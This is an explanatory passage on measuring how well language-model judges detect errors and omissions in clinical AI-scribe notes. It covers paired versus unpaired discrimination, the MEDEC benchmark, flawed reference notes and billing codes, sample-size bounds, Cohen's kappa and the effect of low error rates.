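| A | 95 | 94 |
| B | 85 | 84 |
| C | 75 | 74 |
| D | 65 | 64 |
| E | 55 | 54 |

Every flawed copy scores below its own original, or *clean twin*, so the judge's paired discrimination is a perfect 1.0. But a hospital has only one version of each note, so it must choose a cut-off. If it flags every note below 70, it flags two of the five flawed notes and two of the five clean ones. No other cut-off does much better, because scores differ far more from note to note than between a note and its twin. At best, the hospital flags one more flawed note than clean notes.

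A fairer measure for this purpose compares each flawed note with every clean note. Here the flawed note scores lower in 15 of 25 comparisons, or 0.60, which is only slightly better than guessing. AUROC usually refers to this measure, but the AUROC that Farrow and colleagues report for their rubrics compares each answer only with its own twin.

The average score from Fox and colleagues' pipeline for finding missing facts had the same problem. Its paired discrimination was 0.762, but the best cut-off that kept false alarms to 10% or less caught only 18.3% of the flawed notes and flagged 8.5% of the clean ones.

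Paired tests are still useful during development, because if a judge can't rank a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, changing the cut-off is unlikely to help.

### A public set of planted errors

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,848 clinical texts. Each is either correct or contains one error, which is a wrong diagnosis, next step, treatment, drug or disease-causing organism.

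For 3,360 of the texts, annotators with medical backgrounds took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the description of the patient. The other 488 came from real patient notes at three hospital systems in Washington state. Medical students planted errors in 244 of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a reader could find it without another document.

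Ben Abacha and colleagues ranked language models mainly by accuracy, the share of texts that a model correctly called flawed or sound. The models date from 2024, so their scores are of little use for judging current ones, but they show how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. The last two columns below follow from the published accuracy and the detection rates for each type of error.

| Model | Accuracy | Flawed texts flagged | Sound texts flagged |
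|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 95% | 62% |

The two accuracies are less than three points apart, but o1-preview flagged most of the texts without errors. A program that flagged every text would have been 51% accurate, because about half the test texts contain an error.

Fox and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran two judge prompts on 300 MEDEC texts. The prompts differed only in whether they also asked if the note was complete. Asking about completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers set both cut-offs to give 10% false alarms, the two prompts detected the same share of errors. The added question had made the judge flag more texts without making it better at telling texts with errors from correct ones.

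Two doctors who tried the same task had accuracies of 79.6% and 71.6%. Some of their mistakes may be arguable. In one text, a woman with heartburn, weakness and mild anemia has a test for blood in her stool, but according to the answer key, her doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy. One of the two doctors marked the text as correct, and the other objected instead to a lack of follow-up after a cervical biopsy.

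*MExAS* (2026), which reuses part of the collection, excluded 966 texts about treatment, drugs or next steps because such questions are more open-ended. It then dropped 48 of the remaining 531 because they refer to a figure the reader can't see.

*MEDIC* (2024) lists the limit of one error per text as a weakness. According to *MedErrBench* (2026), research on finding medical errors still relies mostly on MEDEC, which covers only one language and few kinds of error. Every error in MEDEC replaces correct information with incorrect information, so a judge that does well on it may still be unable to notice a missing fact.

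### From planted errors to real ones

In Fox and colleagues' test, the best ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.939 on added or altered content in their own notes and 0.827 on MEDEC. They take the drop as a sign that constructed errors are cleaner than those in physician-curated data.

The two scores are hard to compare directly because MEDEC has no transcripts. The judge had to rely on medical knowledge and the note, which alone could account for the lower score. The drop shows that a result from one artificial test doesn't carry over to another. But MEDEC's errors are also planted, so neither score measures how well the judge finds errors that occur naturally.

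In a more realistic test, Fox and colleagues ran three methods on 261 notes from the three commercial AI scribes, using the same cut-offs as in the planted-error test. An earlier review by language models had confirmed a missing fact in 87 of the notes and had not confirmed any errors in the other 174.

| Method | Planted omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no known error flagged |
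|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection and false alarms both rose because real notes leave out more facts than the test notes do. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note. The single prompt's cut-off works only if clean notes score 10 out of 10. At least 90% of the clean test notes did, but only about 56% of the real notes with no known error did.

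Some of the new "false alarms" probably point to real errors. Suppose a check has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 10 of the 100 notes the testers believe are clean contain an error. On average, the check flags about 8 of those 10 and 4.5 of the other 90, so its false alarm rate appears to be 12.5%. Fox and colleagues therefore treat the false alarm rates on real notes as upper limits.

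The single prompt worked better when its cut-off was reset to flag only notes that scored below 8. It then found 32.2% of the real notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. That cut-off was chosen using the same notes, so it may do worse on new ones. At the original cut-off, the false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% depending on which scribe had written the notes. A hospital would therefore need to set the cut-off using checked notes from its own product.

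### When the reference answer is wrong

Testers can compare outputs with reference answers instead of planting errors. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, pair simulated consultations with notes that clinicians wrote. Fox and colleagues compared 53 PriMock57 notes and 45 ACI-Bench notes with their transcripts. All 98 notes differed from the transcript in at least one way that could change how someone understands or treats the patient. The PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 such differences and the ACI-Bench notes 7.1.

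In one case, the clinician told the patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. An AI scribe graded against that note would score higher for dropping the doubt than for keeping it.

The 100% figure depends on a strict auditor, which was a language model. When the researchers had a model list the required facts in consultations they had written themselves, it listed 42 per consultation, while the human authors had listed 24. PriMock57's notes are also short summaries by design, so many of the missing facts are probably ones the clinician chose to leave out. But the auditor also found 139 significant statements in the notes that contradict the transcript, or 2.6 per note, and brevity doesn't explain those.

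Reference answers for structured data have similar faults. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) examined public datasets of financial news, lease contracts and personal information. They found plainly wrong answers, and annotators who had extracted an item from one text but not from an equivalent one. This is good evidence that such errors exist, but Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells the software that found the errors, and they give examples without error rates, so the article is weak evidence of how common the errors are.

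Goh and Mueller noticed the problem when their model's apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the reference, and they used leading models to help build replacement datasets. Using models this way can bias the results if people recheck only the reference answers that differ from a model's, because correcting those answers raises that model's score but leaves in place any mistakes it shares with the reference.

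If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can score 100%. Once leading models score close to the reference's own accuracy, a difference of a few points may show only which model repeats more of the annotators' mistakes.

### Billing codes as the reference

Hospitals already hold millions of diagnosis codes, so researchers often use them as free reference answers. HCC Buddy's *A new study graded an AI comorbidity reader against billing codes* (2026) describes a July 2026 paper in the *International Journal of Obesity* that did this. A language model read 350 hospital discharge summaries of patients with obesity and marked four conditions as present or absent. Its F1 scores against the billing codes for the same stays ranged from 0.815 to 0.948.

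The model had only the summary, while the codes may reflect other notes or a coder's mistake. The score can therefore be too high or too low.

| Discharge summary | Billing codes | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions sleep apnea | Leave it out | Present | Wrong, although the model read correctly |
| Doesn't mention sleep apnea | Include it because of another note | Absent | Wrong, although the model read correctly |
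| Repeats an old, mistaken diagnosis | Include it | Present | Right, although the patient doesn't have it |

The researchers also compared the model with a manual review of all 350 summaries. It agreed with the reviewers 96% to 97% of the time on diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnea, but only 86.3% on hyperlipidemia (high blood fats), or about 48 disagreements. The researchers call for expert review and an investigation of the discrepancies before anyone uses the model in practice.

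HCC Buddy objects that a tool which reliably reproduces billed codes will also reproduce the unsupported ones. That overstates the problem somewhat, since an answer based on the summary is some evidence that the summary mentions the condition. But as HCC Buddy points out, a mention doesn't show that the provider dealt with the condition during that stay, and a payment audit would check whether the provider did.

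### How many outputs a test needs

A perfect result from a small sample leaves room for exceptions. If a share p of all cases fail, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all fail is pⁿ. A standard 95% interval uses the value of p at which this chance is 2.5%, which gives

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n).

For 97 failures out of 97, as in the stroke audit, the limit is about 96%. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a simple random sample and the auditors sampled from three bands of payment size. The formula also gives 93% for the 53 PriMock57 notes and 92% for the 45 ACI-Bench notes, matching the intervals that Fox and colleagues report.

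If none of n cases fails, the true failure rate p is probably below 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which allows a one-sided 5% chance of error. A check that flags none of 30 clean notes could therefore still have a false alarm rate of 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean notes with no flags.

Few published tests are that large. On one set of notes, the pipeline flagged one of 47 clean notes, or 2.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 11.1%. In an earlier trial, an early version caught 31.2% of the 32 notes with a missing fact. In a later test with 131 such notes, the detection rate was 16.0%, at about the same false alarm rate.

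Repeating a test on the same notes adds less evidence than testing new ones. Fox and colleagues ran each ordinary judge three times. One design flagged 42% of notes with a missing fact and 32% of clean ones, a gap of 3.3 standard errors if every run is treated as independent. When they reduced the three runs to one majority verdict per note, the gap fell to 1.7 standard errors, small enough that it could be due to chance. Flawed copies of a note from the same consultation are also not independent, because they share a transcript and most of their text.

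### What agreement between graders shows

Testers often ask two people or two models to grade the same outputs and report how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck. If two graders each flag 5% of outputs at random, they will agree on 90.5%, mostly because both pass nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then

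κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

The two random graders therefore have a kappa of 0. Kappa also depends on how common errors are. Two graders who agree on 95% of outputs have a kappa of 0.90 if each flags half of all outputs, but only 0.47 if each flags 5%.

Fox and colleagues had two generations of one language model grade the seriousness of 171 possible mistakes as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models agreed on 66%, but chance would have produced about 59% agreement, so kappa was only 0.177. Of the 52 mistakes that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

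Written definitions of the grades improved agreement. With them, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.662 on a larger set. Some of the increase may come from using different models and items, since a comparison closer to the original gave a kappa of 0.50 to 0.56.

With the definitions, one model rated 64% of 472 mistakes critical, compared with 51% without them. The higher kappa doesn't show which share is closer to the truth, because kappa measures only agreement, and two graders who follow the same overly strict rule will agree with each other.

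The lead author, a physician, later graded ten facts that the pipeline had called critical. The physician called only one critical without seeing the pipeline's grades, and six after looking at the context. An outside clinician who applied the same definitions to other errors gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases. Two graders can agree because they read the same incomplete document, as coders and auditors did when both relied on a poor discharge summary.

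### When errors are rare

About half of MEDEC's texts contain an error. That is convenient for measuring a check, and it doesn't distort the detection rate or the false alarm rate, because each comes from only one of the two sets. It does make the warnings look more reliable than they would be in ordinary work. If p is the share of outputs with an error, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

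share of flags that are true = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

The table applies this to three results from Fox and colleagues. At the cut-off used here, the ordinary judge found 51.3% of the flawed MEDEC texts, with 10% false alarms. The other columns include 15%, roughly the share of scribe notes in which Fox and colleagues confirmed an omission, and 4%, the share of flawed texts in the collection that *MExAS* assembled.

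| Check | 50% contain an error | 15% | 4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, missing facts | 90% | 62% | 28% | 8% |
| Single prompt, missing facts | 86% | 51% | 20% | 6% |
| Ordinary judge, MEDEC errors | 84% | 48% | 18% | 5% |

When errors are rare, the share of warnings that are true depends on d/f, the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. This ratio is about 9 for the pipeline, 6 for the single prompt and 5 for the ordinary judge. If 1% of outputs contain an error, it must be 99 for half the warnings to be true. A check that finds 80% of errors would then need a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. By the 3/n rule, a hospital could be reasonably sure of a rate that low only after the check had passed about 370 clean outputs without a single flag.
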